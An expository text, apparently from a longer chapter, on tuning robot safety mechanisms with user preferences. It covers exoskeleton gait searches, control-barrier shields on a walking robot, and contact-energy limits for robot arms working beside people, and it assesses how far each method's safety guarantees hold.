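Li and colleagues list the high noise in the labels as a limitation, and suggest that the noise may depend on a wearer's experience and on the order of the gaits. To label consistently, a wearer has to remember every earlier gait, whereas a comparison involves only the last two. Someone whose first gait is terrible may call the second one "neutral", then call that same gait "bad" an hour later, after trying several better ones.

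Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) combine all three algorithms in a software toolbox, *POLAR*. They recommend treating labels as the noisiest kind of answer, followed by suggestions and then comparisons. A suggestion can be unreliable because a wearer may ask for a faster gait, for example, then find it uncomfortable. In their simulations, each added kind of answer still improved learning.

This makes safety harder, because only the labels, which are the noisiest kind of answer, indicate where the region of avoidance begins. A wearer who says "very bad" by mistake can rule out good gaits nearby, while calling a frightening gait only "bad" can keep it available. More labels help, but collecting them near the threshold means having the wearer try more gaits that may be "very bad".

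### Wearers with paraplegia, and other devices

Li and colleagues wrote that firm conclusions would require trials with people who have complete motor paraplegia and so cannot voluntarily move their legs. Tucker's thesis describes trials with two such people, one with more than 300 hours of experience in Atalante and the other with fewer than 30. These trials used a smaller gait library that has European certification for clinical use, with settings for step length, steps per minute and how far the wearer's center of mass shifts forward or backward.

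On the first day, ROIAL chose 15 gaits for each person, who rated them using the same four labels as before. On the second day, LineCoSpar searched for a favorite over another 15 trials for one person and 25 for the other. The two people's maps from the first day were similar, but their favorites differed, with 74 steps per minute for one and 80 for the other. Each person then walked once more with their predicted favorite, without knowing what it was, and labeled it "good". This shows that the procedure is feasible with the people Atalante is meant for. But one final walk each, with no other gait for comparison, is little evidence that LineCoSpar found the best gait, and it doesn't test whether ROIAL avoided bad ones.

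The same combination of algorithms also tuned how Atalante turns. One non-disabled wearer completed 100 trials with six settings, which had 275,400 possible combinations. The resulting settings were close to those an expert had reached after about two months of manual tuning, and the expert judged the turns comparable. The exception was the shift in the center of mass, because the expert's value of −80 mm lay outside the algorithm's search range of −20 to 20 mm.

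Other researchers have also used preferences to tune wearable robots. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) describes a method for tuning four settings of an ankle exoskeleton, on the grounds that measures of the body's effort or movement usually capture only one part of what a user cares about. Tucker, Li and colleagues' toolbox also helped find gait settings for AMPRO3, a powered prosthetic leg. Li later added ROIAL's region of interest to LineCoSpar, for robots that have a separate safety controller.

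### Feeling unsafe and being unsafe

ROIAL treats every "very bad" label the same way, although the label covers both feeling unsafe and severe discomfort. If a wearer gives it because a strap digs into her thigh, the engineer should probably adjust the strap, but if she nearly fell, the gait may need to be off limits to everyone.

A wearer can also feel unsafe in a gait that is physically sound, especially on the first day in the exoskeleton. That mistake rules out some good gaits, which is usually acceptable. A gait that feels fine but is dangerous is a much more serious problem. If a gait makes the wearer fall once in 200 walks, a single trial will go well 99.5% of the time, and the wearer may honestly call the gait "good".

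The LineCoSpar study suggests that comfort and stability can be only loosely related. A statically stable walker keeps its center of mass over its feet, while a dynamically stable one partly relies on the next step to stay upright. Tucker and colleagues tested whether a simple measure of each kind of stability could predict the wearers' choices. For one person, the static measure predicted every choice and the dynamic measure only 12.5% of them. For another, the dynamic measure predicted every choice and the static measure half. Every gait in the study was designed to be dynamically stable, so these two people were expressing different tastes in how to keep their balance. Their choices don't show how close a gait is to causing a fall.

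People with a complete spinal cord injury often have little or no feeling in their legs, so they may not notice when the exoskeleton has pressed on their skin for too long. To prevent pressure sores, the researchers therefore paused the trials with the two paraplegic wearers for five minutes every 20 minutes, regardless of how the wearers labeled the gait.

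## A walking robot whose safety margin was set by a user's preferences

*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) used a user's answers to tune the safety mechanism itself, unlike the exoskeleton trials, where the skin-protection breaks did not depend on the wearers' answers. The robot, a four-legged Unitree A1, had to walk to a goal without hitting obstacles. The user compared its runs, and the answers determined its safety margin, the extra distance and speed it kept in reserve for errors.

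### A number that must not fall below zero

The A1's shield uses a control barrier function, a number h that the robot calculates from its current state. It is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. If the kitchen arm must keep its mug at least 30 cm from the seated person, the simplest choice for h is the distance in meters from the mug to the person, minus 0.3. At 80 cm, h is 0.5, and at 30 cm it is 0.

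A positive h is not enough, because a fast arm could make it negative a moment later. The shield therefore limits how quickly h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

The engineer chooses α, a positive number. If α is 2 per second, the arm may approach the person at up to 1 meter per second when h is 0.5, at up to 0.2 when h is 0.1, and not at all when h is 0. If h becomes negative because the person leans in, the arm must back away. When the arm approaches a motionless person as fast as the condition allows, h halves about every 0.35 seconds but never reaches zero. A larger α lets the arm move faster near the boundary but doesn't change where the boundary is.

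Cosner and colleagues take their definition from a 2014 paper by Aaron Ames and two co-authors. The definition requires that in every state at least one command meets the condition, since otherwise the robot could reach a state where nothing it does is safe. The condition can use other functions of h, but a fixed multiple of h is common, as in the navigation filters of *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

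The robot's ordinary controller doesn't need to account for the safety condition. It proposes a command, and the shield picks the nearest one that meets the condition. With h at 0.2 and α at 2, the arm may approach at up to 0.4 meters per second, so the shield leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 unchanged and reduces 0.8 to 0.4. For a robot that can steer, the nearest allowed command may be a turn. This calculation assumes that the robot can change its speed immediately. A machine that is heavier or slower to respond needs a version of the condition that also includes how fast h is already changing.

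### Four parameters and a robot that would not advance

For the shield's calculations, Cosner and colleagues treated the A1 as a point that drives forward and turns. Twenty times a second, the shield set a forward speed and turning rate, and a separate walking controller moved the legs to match them. The robot estimated the obstacles' positions from camera images, since it was not given them in advance.

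Each obstacle had its own h, equal to the clearance between the robot and the obstacle minus a term that was largest when the robot faced the obstacle. Without that term, turning would not immediately change h, so the shield could only slow the robot down.

The legs never follow a command exactly, and the cameras misplace obstacles. Cosner and colleagues therefore made the condition stricter:

rate of change of h − φ·s² − a − b·(size of the command) ≥ −α·h

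Here s measures how strongly a command affects h, and the size of the command combines forward speed and turning rate. The user's answers tuned four parameters:

- **α** sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary of the safe set.
- **φ** allows for the difference between the commanded motion and what the legs do.
- **a** is a fixed allowance for errors in the obstacles' estimated positions.
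- **b** is an allowance for the same errors that grows with the command. If the robot is wrong about where an obstacle is, it is also wrong about how a given movement will change h, and a larger movement makes that mistake larger.

Cosner and colleagues proved that the shield tolerates position errors up to a chosen size if a and b are large enough. They calculated large enough values by multiplying the largest error by the maximum rate at which each term of the condition can change with an obstacle's position. This calculation assumes that every term is at its worst at the same time.

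Cosner and colleagues simulated a setting derived this way, with α = 2, φ = 0.5, a = 0.0651 and b = 0.485. The robot stayed safe but failed to make progress toward its goal. They consider this typical of systems in which engineers design each part for its own worst case, because the caution adds up.

### 120 runs in three places

To choose better values, they modified LineCoSpar, the algorithm that searched for favorite gaits along random lines. In each iteration, the robot tried three settings, and the user compared the runs and gave each an ordinal label, "safe" or "unsafe". The comparisons were meant to capture performance and the labels were meant to capture safety, but both feed into a single utility. The model therefore treats every unsafe run as worse than every safe one, even a safe run in which the robot gets nowhere.

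The safety-aware version considers only settings whose estimated utility, minus half a standard deviation, is above the threshold for "safe". According to the model, such a setting has at least a 69% chance of being acceptable. This rule is stricter than the one in the exoskeleton experiment but looser than the one for the drone. Averaged over 50 runs with artificial utility functions, the safety-aware version tried fewer unsafe settings than ordinary LineCoSpar and found the best setting almost as accurately.

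Cosner and colleagues argue that a strict rule is unnecessary because the shield is active in every trial. The shield tolerates some error whenever all four parameters are positive, so they treat an "unsafe" setting as undesirable but not catastrophic. However, their search range also included zero for φ, a and b.

They allowed 13,310 combinations, and the search had three stages:

1. In simulation, the robot completed 30 iterations, or 90 runs. The researchers shifted the measured position of each obstacle by 10 cm to imitate camera errors. The user's preferred setting took the robot between the obstacles, and the search produced what the paper describes as only minor safety violations.
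2. In a laboratory, the physical robot continued for seven iterations, until the user was satisfied. A motion capture system recorded the true positions for comparison.
3. On grass outdoors, three more iterations were enough to satisfy the user again. The researchers then tried the final setting with other arrangements of obstacles.

### How close the robot may come

The preferred parameters are hard to interpret on their own, but the condition becomes simple when the robot walks straight at an obstacle without turning. In that case s is 1, each meter forward lowers h by one meter, and the condition becomes

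speed ≤ (α·h − φ − a) / (1 + b)

The last two columns of this table are calculated from that formula and do not appear in the paper. They show where the robot has to start slowing from its top speed of 0.3 meters per second and where it has to stop.

| Setting preferred | α, φ, a, b | Starts slowing at h = | Stops at h = |
|---|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.015 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Indoors | 4, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
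| Outdoors | 5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

In a head-on approach, h is the clearance minus a constant that the paper does not report, so the actual gap is somewhat larger than these values. If the constant stayed the same, the final setting lets the robot come about 27 cm closer than the setting preferred in simulation.

The margin shrank at every stage. The outdoor value of α, 5, was the highest in the search range, so the margin might have shrunk further if the engineers had set a higher limit.

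By the same formula, the robot would stop at 0.28 with the provable setting, closer to the obstacle than with the setting preferred in simulation, although the provable setting was the one that blocked it. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a large b also penalizes turning, which would make it harder to steer around an obstacle. Or the paper may list a and b in the wrong order. For a position error of 10 cm and an α of 2, the proof requires a to be at least 0.2, but the printed value is 0.0651. With the two values swapped, the robot would stop at 0.49, earlier than with any of the preferred settings.

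### Which guarantee survives

Researchers who worked on the method describe its safety guarantees differently. Tucker and colleagues write in their toolbox paper that preferences can tune such a shield "while still preserving safety guarantees". Cosner (2025) concedes in a doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, that combining learning with this kind of control "may sacrifice formal guarantees". Which description is right depends on the kind of error.

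The guarantee against errors in the walking survives in a weaker form. Suppose the robot knows exactly where the obstacles are, can always carry out a command that meets the condition, and moves at a velocity that differs from the command by at most δ. If it starts in the safe set, then

h ≥ −δ² / (4·φ·α)

at every moment. The robot may leave the safe set, but only by a known amount. Cosner and colleagues plot this bound for δ = 1. It comes to −0.14 for the setting preferred in simulation, −0.10 indoors and −0.50 outdoors. An error of 1 is very large for a robot with a top speed of 0.3 meters per second, and with δ = 0.3 the outdoor bound is about −0.05. Even so, the last round of tuning made the bound almost five times looser, because φ fell from 0.6 to 0.1. A user watching the robot cross a lawn has no way to notice that.

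None of the three preferred settings has the guarantee against camera errors at the level the researchers had calculated. The proof requires a minimum value of b that is the same for every α and φ, and b is below that minimum in all three settings and zero in the indoor one. The search only covered values of b up to 0.05, which is below the provable value on either reading of the printed numbers, so no answers from the user could have led to a setting that the proof covers.

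When the robot walks straight at an obstacle, the parameter a still covers any overestimate of the distance up to a/α, which is 17 cm for the setting preferred in simulation, 10 cm indoors and 8 cm outdoors. The parameter b is meant to cover errors in the obstacle's direction, but the final settings offer little protection against those.

The theory also does not formally consider the robot's physical limits, so the shield may require a movement that the robot cannot make. Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to Cosner and colleagues' work in *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*. The A1 could back up at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and the condition may require a faster retreat if the cameras first detect a table leg at very close range. When no command met the condition, Cosner and colleagues counted the case as unsafe. They also clipped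 commands to the allowed range.

The obstacles in these experiments also stood still. *Can I join you?* (2026) describes a similar filter for robots that move in a group with one that a person steers. The filter treats the steered robot as fixed until the next update. Because that robot may not move as the calculation assumes, the paper calls the filter a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of avoiding collisions. A household robot would face the same problem with a child running through a kitchen, who is at least as unpredictable as the steered robot.

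### What a satisfied user has not seen

The argument for relaxing the worst-case values is practical, since a household robot that stops in every doorway is useless. Cosner and colleagues point out that engineers already give up theoretical guarantees and tune such controllers by hand to get acceptable performance. The preference method makes this tuning systematic and lets someone without training in control theory do it, while keeping a shield with known structure in place.

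The main objection is that the user judges only the runs they see, and those can all go well even if the robot sometimes collides with things, just as a gait that rarely causes a fall can look safe. Even if all nine outdoor runs had used the final setting, a robot that hits something in an average of one run in 20 would have had a 63% chance of completing all nine without a collision.

More trials would not entirely solve this, because a safety margin only helps when something goes wrong. When the cameras work well, a robot that stops at h = 0.10 and one that stops at 0.37 both avoid the obstacle, but the first reaches the goal sooner, so the user reasonably prefers it. If the cameras place an obstacle 30 cm too far away, however, the first robot ends up at −0.20, outside the safe set, and the second at 0.07. Unless the trials include such errors, users' comparisons will tend to favor smaller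 margins.

The A1 results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The user's preferred margin was largest in simulation, the only stage where the researchers deliberately introduced position errors. But the three stages also differed in other ways, and the real cameras may have been accurate enough to justify a smaller margin. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the indoor trials with and without artificial camera errors and compare the settings users choose.

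People also seem to judge safety by what they can see. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), ten participants encountered a driverless factory vehicle that swerved to avoid them. They said their discomfort came mainly from how far to the side it passed and when it began to swerve. Designers can use both findings to improve comfort, but cannot tell from either how large a sensor error the vehicle could tolerate. The paper describes its findings as indicative because the sample was small.

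A manufacturer could use the same method and keep the guarantee by restricting the search to settings that the proof covers. The user would then choose among provably safe margins, for example trading a higher α against a larger a. This helps only if some of those settings let the robot do its job, and the one that Cosner and colleagues tried did not. Better cameras would make such settings easier to find, since the required a and b shrink in proportion to the largest position error.

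### Keeping the guarantee while personalizing

Janwani and colleagues combined preferences with a guarantee in another way. Their shield always keeps a backup maneuver available that respects the robot's speed limits and leads to safety. The choice of maneuver affects where the robot can go. They designed three for a tracked vehicle driven remotely around a traffic cone. The vehicle either turns away from the cone and drives forward, drives straight away from it without turning, or turns toward it and reverses.

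The driver pressed buttons to label the right maneuver at each moment, and a neural network learned to predict these labels from about 0.75 seconds of driving data. It reached 97% accuracy on a dataset of 19,000 points. Before switching, the shield checks that the new maneuver is also safe from the current position, so a wrong prediction can annoy the driver but does not remove the protection. In the reported test, h stayed positive and the commands stayed within the vehicle's limits. The cone did not move, so the test did not cover moving people.

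Cosner's laboratory at Tufts now has a similar aim. It looks for parts of a safety method that people can adjust to their preferences without losing the safety guarantee, and it plans to develop ways to adjust them safely while the robot is in use.

Other researchers have made the barrier function less cautious by learning it from data. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on a fixed set of recordings. Only a few of the recorded states had safety labels, and the researchers extended those labels to the rest. The recordings could come from imperfect controllers or from a person driving, so the robot did not have to explore during training. On real robots avoiding moving obstacles, the method was statistically safer and less conservative than existing ones. However, this evidence comes from tests, and a learned function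 can be wrong in situations the recordings don't cover.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets users specify what to avoid with images and uses a calibration step to set the level of caution. In its experiments, a calibration level of 0.01 made the filter intervene earlier and leave more room than a level of 0.1. An engineer can choose the level based on how much harm an error would cause, without asking anyone which run looked better.

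Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, personalized a barrier function that is only advisory. A person flies a drone with a handheld device while a shield calculates a safe command. The device pushes against the person's hand in proportion to the difference between the person's command and the safe one, but the drone still follows the person's command. Afterwards, the person replays the flight and marks where the push should have been stronger or weaker. An algorithm then adjusts two gains, one for the distance to an obstacle and one for the speed of approach.

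In simulation, using one pair of gains for every obstacle reduced the mean squared error between the actual and desired force by 19%. Learning separate gains for the two most relevant types of object reduced it by 23%. In a demonstration with a real drone and three obstacles, the operator asked for a stronger push near the first, none near the second and a weaker one near the third. After learning, the push near the second obstacle disappeared.

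An operator who can see the second obstacle may be right to find that warning distracting. If the same shield controlled the drone directly, the new gains would leave the limit around the obstacle in place, but the shield would intervene later and have to brake harder. The guarantee would then depend on whether the drone could brake that hard, which the operator's edits to the force do not account for.

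## A robot arm beside a person: a shield below, preferences above

The user of the walking robot and the operator of the drone could both change how their safety mechanism behaved. In another design, engineers build the shield separately from the part that learns. A robot arm's proposed actions come from a learned policy or an owner's preferences, and the shield below checks each one before the motors carry it out.

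*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An engineer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always be true and which events must follow others. The engineer also supplies a rough model of everything the surroundings might do. Before any learning starts, a program computes the shield from the rules and the model.

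Their example is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 liters. Up to 1 liter flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change to limit wear. A learner controls the valve and tries to save heating energy. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Starting from 93, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow bring the level to 99, but starting from 94 they bring it to the forbidden 100. The shield therefore has to act several seconds before the tank would reach its limit.

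The program finds such limits by treating the task as a game the machine plays against its surroundings. It marks every forbidden state, then every state from which the surroundings could force the machine into a marked one, and repeats the second step until no new states qualify. The unmarked states form the safe set. The shield allows any action that is certain to keep the machine in that set, so it restricts the learner no more than the model requires.

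A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The shields for robot arms described below work the second way, because an arm can make infinitely many movements, which can't all be listed.

In their 2025 review, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model. The shield can keep a robot out of every state marked "collision", but it can't make sure that a camera recognizes an object correctly.

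They also describe shields that permit a small risk, for situations where nobody can rule out an accident entirely. These shields can allow more total risk than their limit. In one example, a machine takes four steps, and at each step it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The limit is a 10% chance of disaster over all four steps. A shield that checks only whether the machine can still meet the limit from now on will allow the risky action every time, because the machine could always choose safe actions afterwards. If the machine takes the risk at all four steps, the chance of disaster is 34%.

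### One control cycle

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) gave a simulated six-joint arm on a workbench a shield without such a risk allowance. A learned policy chooses a new target for the joints five times a second, and the shield checks the movement 250 times a second. A person moving at 2 meters per second can cover 40 cm between two decisions of the policy, but only 8 mm between two checks.

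Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, developed this into SARA shield, which they tested on a real arm. There, one control cycle lasts 6 milliseconds. In its basic form, which avoids all contact while the arm is moving, a cycle has five steps:

1. The shield works out how the arm would move toward the policy's latest target, and takes the part of that movement that falls in the next cycle.
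2. It appends a failsafe movement, which brakes the arm to a full stop along the same path.
3. It calculates all the space that each link of the arm could occupy during this combined movement, and all the space that each part of the person's body could occupy in the same time. This is called reachability analysis. To keep it fast, the shield represents links and limbs as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
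4. It checks whether the two spaces overlap in any interval before the arm would be at rest.
5. If they don't overlap, the arm carries out the intended part of the movement and keeps the new stop in reserve. If they do, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check.

For the kitchen arm, which needs 0.2 seconds to stop, each check would cover about 0.21 seconds. A hand moving at up to 1.6 meters per second can travel 33 cm in that time. With 3 cm for camera error and 3 cm for a 20-millisecond measurement delay, the shield has to allow for the hand ending up anywhere within 39 cm of its measured position. It does not predict what the person is likely to do.

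### Why the guarantee lasts

Each check covers only a fraction of a second, but by induction the checks protect the person for as long as the arm runs. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. For any later cycle, we assume that the arm has a verified stop in reserve. If the next movement passes the check, the arm carries it out and has a new verified stop. If the movement fails, the arm uses the stop it already has, which the shield verified against everything the person could do in the meantime. Either way, the arm begins the next cycle at rest or with a verified stop in reserve, so the same reasoning applies.

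This argument does not depend on the quality of the policy. An arm that chooses its targets at random is as well protected as one that has trained for months, which makes the method useful for exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel required a likely way back to a home state. Here the home state is a full stop, and the arm must always be able to reach it in time.

The argument does depend on several assumptions about the arm, the sensors and the person.

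The sensors have to locate every part of the person's body within a known error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in a laboratory, and they write that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work. But the error bound has to hold even when a cupboard door hides someone's arm, and that is hard to guarantee with a household camera.

The person must not move faster than the assumed speed, which is 2 meters per second in the 2022 work and 1.6 in SARA shield. Both works cite the same safety standard for this speed.

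The shield requires the arm to follow its planned path within a known error and to be safe once stopped. The second condition is reasonable for an arm fixed to a table, but not for a two-legged robot that may fall over when its motors stop. Even for the arm, it covers only contact with the machine. Thumm and Althoff limit joint acceleration to 2 radians per second squared in ordinary movement, but allow braking at up to 10 in an emergency. Braking that hard slows a point 70 cm from the joint at about 7 meters per second squared, or 0.7 times gravity, which would probably throw coffee out of a full mug. The shield would then stop the arm in time but still cause a scald, unless an engineer had included the coffee in the model.

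### Letting the arm touch someone

Robot engineers call this approach speed and separation monitoring. The robot must be at rest before a person can reach it. Factories often do this with a light curtain, a row of beams around the robot that stops it when anyone crosses them. Reachability analysis lets the arm keep moving with a person as little as 20 cm away, but the arm must still stop whenever contact is possible. An arm with only this shield could never press a washcloth to someone's back or take an object from their hand while moving.

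The alternative is power and force limiting, which permits contact if it is gentle enough. SARA shield measures gentleness by kinetic energy, E = ½mv², where m is the effective mass in the collision and v is the speed. When the spaces of the arm and the person overlap, the shield checks whether the arm's energy would be below the limit for the body part it might touch, rather than rejecting the movement automatically.

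The limit depends heavily on whether the person can move away. The arm may push a hand aside, which is a free contact, or trap it against a table or between two of its own links, which is a clamped contact. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which the safe contact force was up to 20 times higher for free contacts than for clamped ones.

The shield treats a contact as clamped unless it can rule that out. A hand can't be trapped against a table if it can't reach the table in time, if the gap between the arm and the table stays wider than the hand, or if every point on the link is moving away from the table. For each body part, the shield uses a width that 95% of people don't exceed, so someone has to tell the system if a larger person works beside the arm. If two hands could be on top of each other, the shield adds their widths.

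These are some of the limits in joules. A blunt surface has the same limit in both kinds of contact.

| Body part | Blunt surface | Edge, free | Edge, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The limits for blunt contact come from a draft of the international standard for industrial robots. Most of the limits for edges come from laboratory tests on substitutes for human tissue, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like the dew claws used in those tests. The edge limits are therefore less certain than their decimal places make them look.

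The energy limits can be converted into speeds. Thumm and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kg at one point on their robot arm. With that mass, a blunt surface may hit a hand at up to 0.48 meters per second but a face at only 0.23, and an edge that could clamp a hand may move at no more than 0.10. The draft standard also has a simple mode that treats any contact below 0.25 meters per second as safe. At that speed, the same effective mass carries 0.13 joules, slightly above the limit for the face and more than six times the limit for a clamping edge. Thumm and colleagues also object that the simple mode is not safe for heavy robots or sharp tools.

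Permitting contact also requires assuming that the person doesn't actively move into the arm, because the shield limits only the arm's energy. The draft standard gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so a hand swinging at 1.6 meters per second carries about 0.77 joules, more than the 0.49 joules the shield allows the arm to bring to a blunt contact.

### How much faster, and how well tested

To measure what a less restrictive shield gains, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and tightening screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated how far an arm moving among these people would have got with each safety method, compared with the same arm without a shield. These are the averages for an arm with a blunt tool:

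| Method | Share of movement completed | Provably safe under the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | no |
| Stop at the last moment before possible contact | 59.2% | yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | yes |

The difference between the last two rows comes from recognizing free contacts, which were the most common kind. The people in the recordings weren't reacting to a moving arm, so the simulation might have been too favorable. But in a test with the real arm running beside a person, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the movement and the method that stops before contact completed 55.9%. Both figures are close to the simulated ones.

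Two experiments checked whether contacts stayed within the limits. In the one for clamped contacts, Thumm and colleagues pressed the arm against a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 exceeded its force limit. They entered the person's position by hand, so this tested the speed control but not the detection of people. They also used a separate force sensor to make the arm react within a tenth of a second of touching something. SARA shield limits the first impact, but it needs a reaction like this to keep the arm from continuing to squeeze.

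The researchers tested free contacts by having the arm strike a pendulum. A motion-tracking system measured how high the pendulum swung, which gives the energy it received. They tested five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and pendulum masses from 1.1 to 6.1 kg, with five collisions for nearly every combination. The pendulum's energy never exceeded the limit.

The pendulum measures only the energy transferred to it, so the arm may have carried more. Even in a perfectly elastic collision, an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg transfers at most 66% of its energy to the lightest pendulum, though it transfers nearly all of it to one of 4.1 kg. At higher speeds, the measured energy was far below the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suggest that their assumption of elastic collisions may have been wrong. The result is still reassuring, because the energy that reaches a person is what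 hurts them, but it is weak evidence that the shield calculates the arm's own energy correctly.

### Taking a screw from an open palm

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler energy limit for a task where contact is unavoidable. A small UR3e arm with a two-finger gripper picks objects such as screws out of a person's palm. The arm first learned in simulation. When it was rewarded only for reaching the object, the force on the hand exceeded 50 newtons, the paper's limit for discomfort, in 52% of runs. Adding reward terms for low contact force, smooth movement and slowing down near the hand reduced this to 0.2%, and the arm succeeded in 87% of runs.

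Constrained policy optimization, which limits average cost, succeeded in 33% of runs in the same task and exceeded the force limit in 2.4%. Another method of this kind exceeded the force limit in 0.2% of runs, the same rate as the well-designed reward, but succeeded in only 56%. The reward therefore worked better here than an explicit constraint on average cost. It still didn't guarantee safety, and Mulkana and colleagues found that the policy sometimes produced sudden bursts of speed when its actions included random variation.

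They therefore added a shield when they moved the policy to the real arm. It is a control barrier function, like the one on the walking robot, with h equal to an energy budget minus the gripper's kinetic energy. The budget is 0.30 joules and the mass in the formula is 0.93 kg, so the highest permitted speed is

v = √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93) ≈ 0.80 meters per second

The shield slows any faster command to that speed without changing its direction.

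The speed limit is only accurate if the effective mass used to calculate it is accurate. If the arm's moving links raise the effective mass to 2 kg, a gripper moving at 0.80 meters per second has about 0.64 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice the budget. With the 4.26 kg that Thumm and colleagues calculated for their arm, the same budget would allow only 0.38 meters per second.

Mulkana and colleagues also argue that the energy limit keeps the force below 50 newtons, but that holds only if the contact is soft enough. The draft standard converts energy to peak force in a clamped contact with F = √(2KE), where K is the stiffness of the body part. For 0.30 joules, F stays below 50 newtons only if K is below about 4,200 newtons per meter, or roughly 4 newtons per millimeter of compression. A stiffer hand trapped against a table would experience a larger force.

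The measurements on people are better evidence than this calculation. Twelve people each held out five objects in two positions, three times per position. The force stayed below 10 newtons in all 360 trials and below 7 in 95% of them. Mulkana and colleagues didn't run the same trials without the shield, so nobody can tell how much the shield and the training each contributed to the low forces.

The arm also became less accurate. In 30 separate reaching trials, it ended within 1 cm of its target only half the time. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the simulation and the real arm and partly to the shield, which suppressed small corrections near the target. In the trials with people, some participants moved their hands slightly to help the arm finish.

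### What a learner makes of replaced actions

A shield that replaces actions also changes what the learner experiences. If the policy proposes a fast movement and the shield substitutes a stop, the learner receives a reward for an action it didn't choose. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The learner can receive a penalty for the unsafe proposal, which teaches it to make fewer of them, or it can credit the substitute's reward to its own proposal, which gives it no reason to stop making unsafe ones. With either method, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues instead recommend crediting the reward to the action the machine carried out.

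The same problem would affect an owner's comparisons. Suppose the kitchen arm plans a fast pass beside a seated guest, the shield slows it down, and the owner says she likes the result. If the robot records her answer as approval of the plan instead of the movement she saw, it will learn that she likes fast passes near people instead of slow ones. She may also dislike a run because the arm kept stopping for the guest, and the robot may wrongly conclude that she dislikes the path.

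Shields can speed up learning or slow it down. Könighofer and colleagues trained simulated drones to deliver packages. In one task, they designed the shield as if a second drone were trying to cause a collision. The shielded learner never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed, because the shield handled the hard part, which was avoiding the other drone. In a different task, with wind, shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk led to faster learning and better results than no shield. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly around a building and lowered its final score.

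Thumm and Althoff found both effects with their simulated arm. In the first task, the arm had to reach random positions while a person walked up to the table and worked there. It had a dangerous collision in about 20% of runs without the shield and in none with it. Both versions reached a success rate of about 65%, though the unshielded one learned slightly faster. With the shield, about 10% of runs failed because the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, and 25% failed because time ran out, mostly when the person was blocking the way.

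In the second task, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded arm collided in almost every run during the first half of training and in about a quarter of runs after that, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. A collision ended the run, so the unshielded arm rarely explored beyond the person, while the shielded arm could stop, wait and try something else.

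The shield didn't reduce the final success rate in either task, though people commonly worry that safety mechanisms will. But these results don't show that a shield always helps a robot learn around people. Both tasks used a single recording of one person, shifted by up to 20 cm and up to a second, and the recorded person couldn't react to the arm.

Frequent emergency stops are still a nuisance. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes changing an unsafe action earlier, by replacing it with another action or moving it to the nearest safe one, so that the arm needs fewer failsafe stops. The researchers tested this in simulation and demonstrated it on a real six-joint arm near people.

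### Handing over a screwdriver on request

With a shield in place, the layer above it can learn what the user wants without having to guarantee safety as well. Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, built such a layer, but it learns from language instead of preference comparisons. A user might say, "Hand me the screwdriver, and make sure the handle is pointing towards me." A large language model then produces three things:

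- **A plan:** the sequence of skills the robot should use, such as picking up the screwdriver and handing it over.
- **Motion preferences:** short programs that score how well a way of performing each skill fits the request, for example by measuring where the handle points.
- **A controller setting:** one of several presets that engineers prepared, which determine how fast and how gently the arm moves.

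The robot also has a learned estimate of how likely each movement is to succeed. Many earlier methods added such an estimate to a preference score, but Thumm and colleagues multiply the two, which matters when one of them is low. Suppose gripping the screwdriver by its tip presents the handle perfectly, for a preference score of 1.0, but succeeds only 30% of the time. Gripping it further up the metal rod has a preference score of 0.6 and succeeds 60% of the time. Adding the two numbers favors the tip, by 1.3 to 1.2, while multiplying them favors the rod, by 0.36 to 0.30. The product is a better measure because the user needs the robot both to succeed and to hand over the screwdriver the right way.

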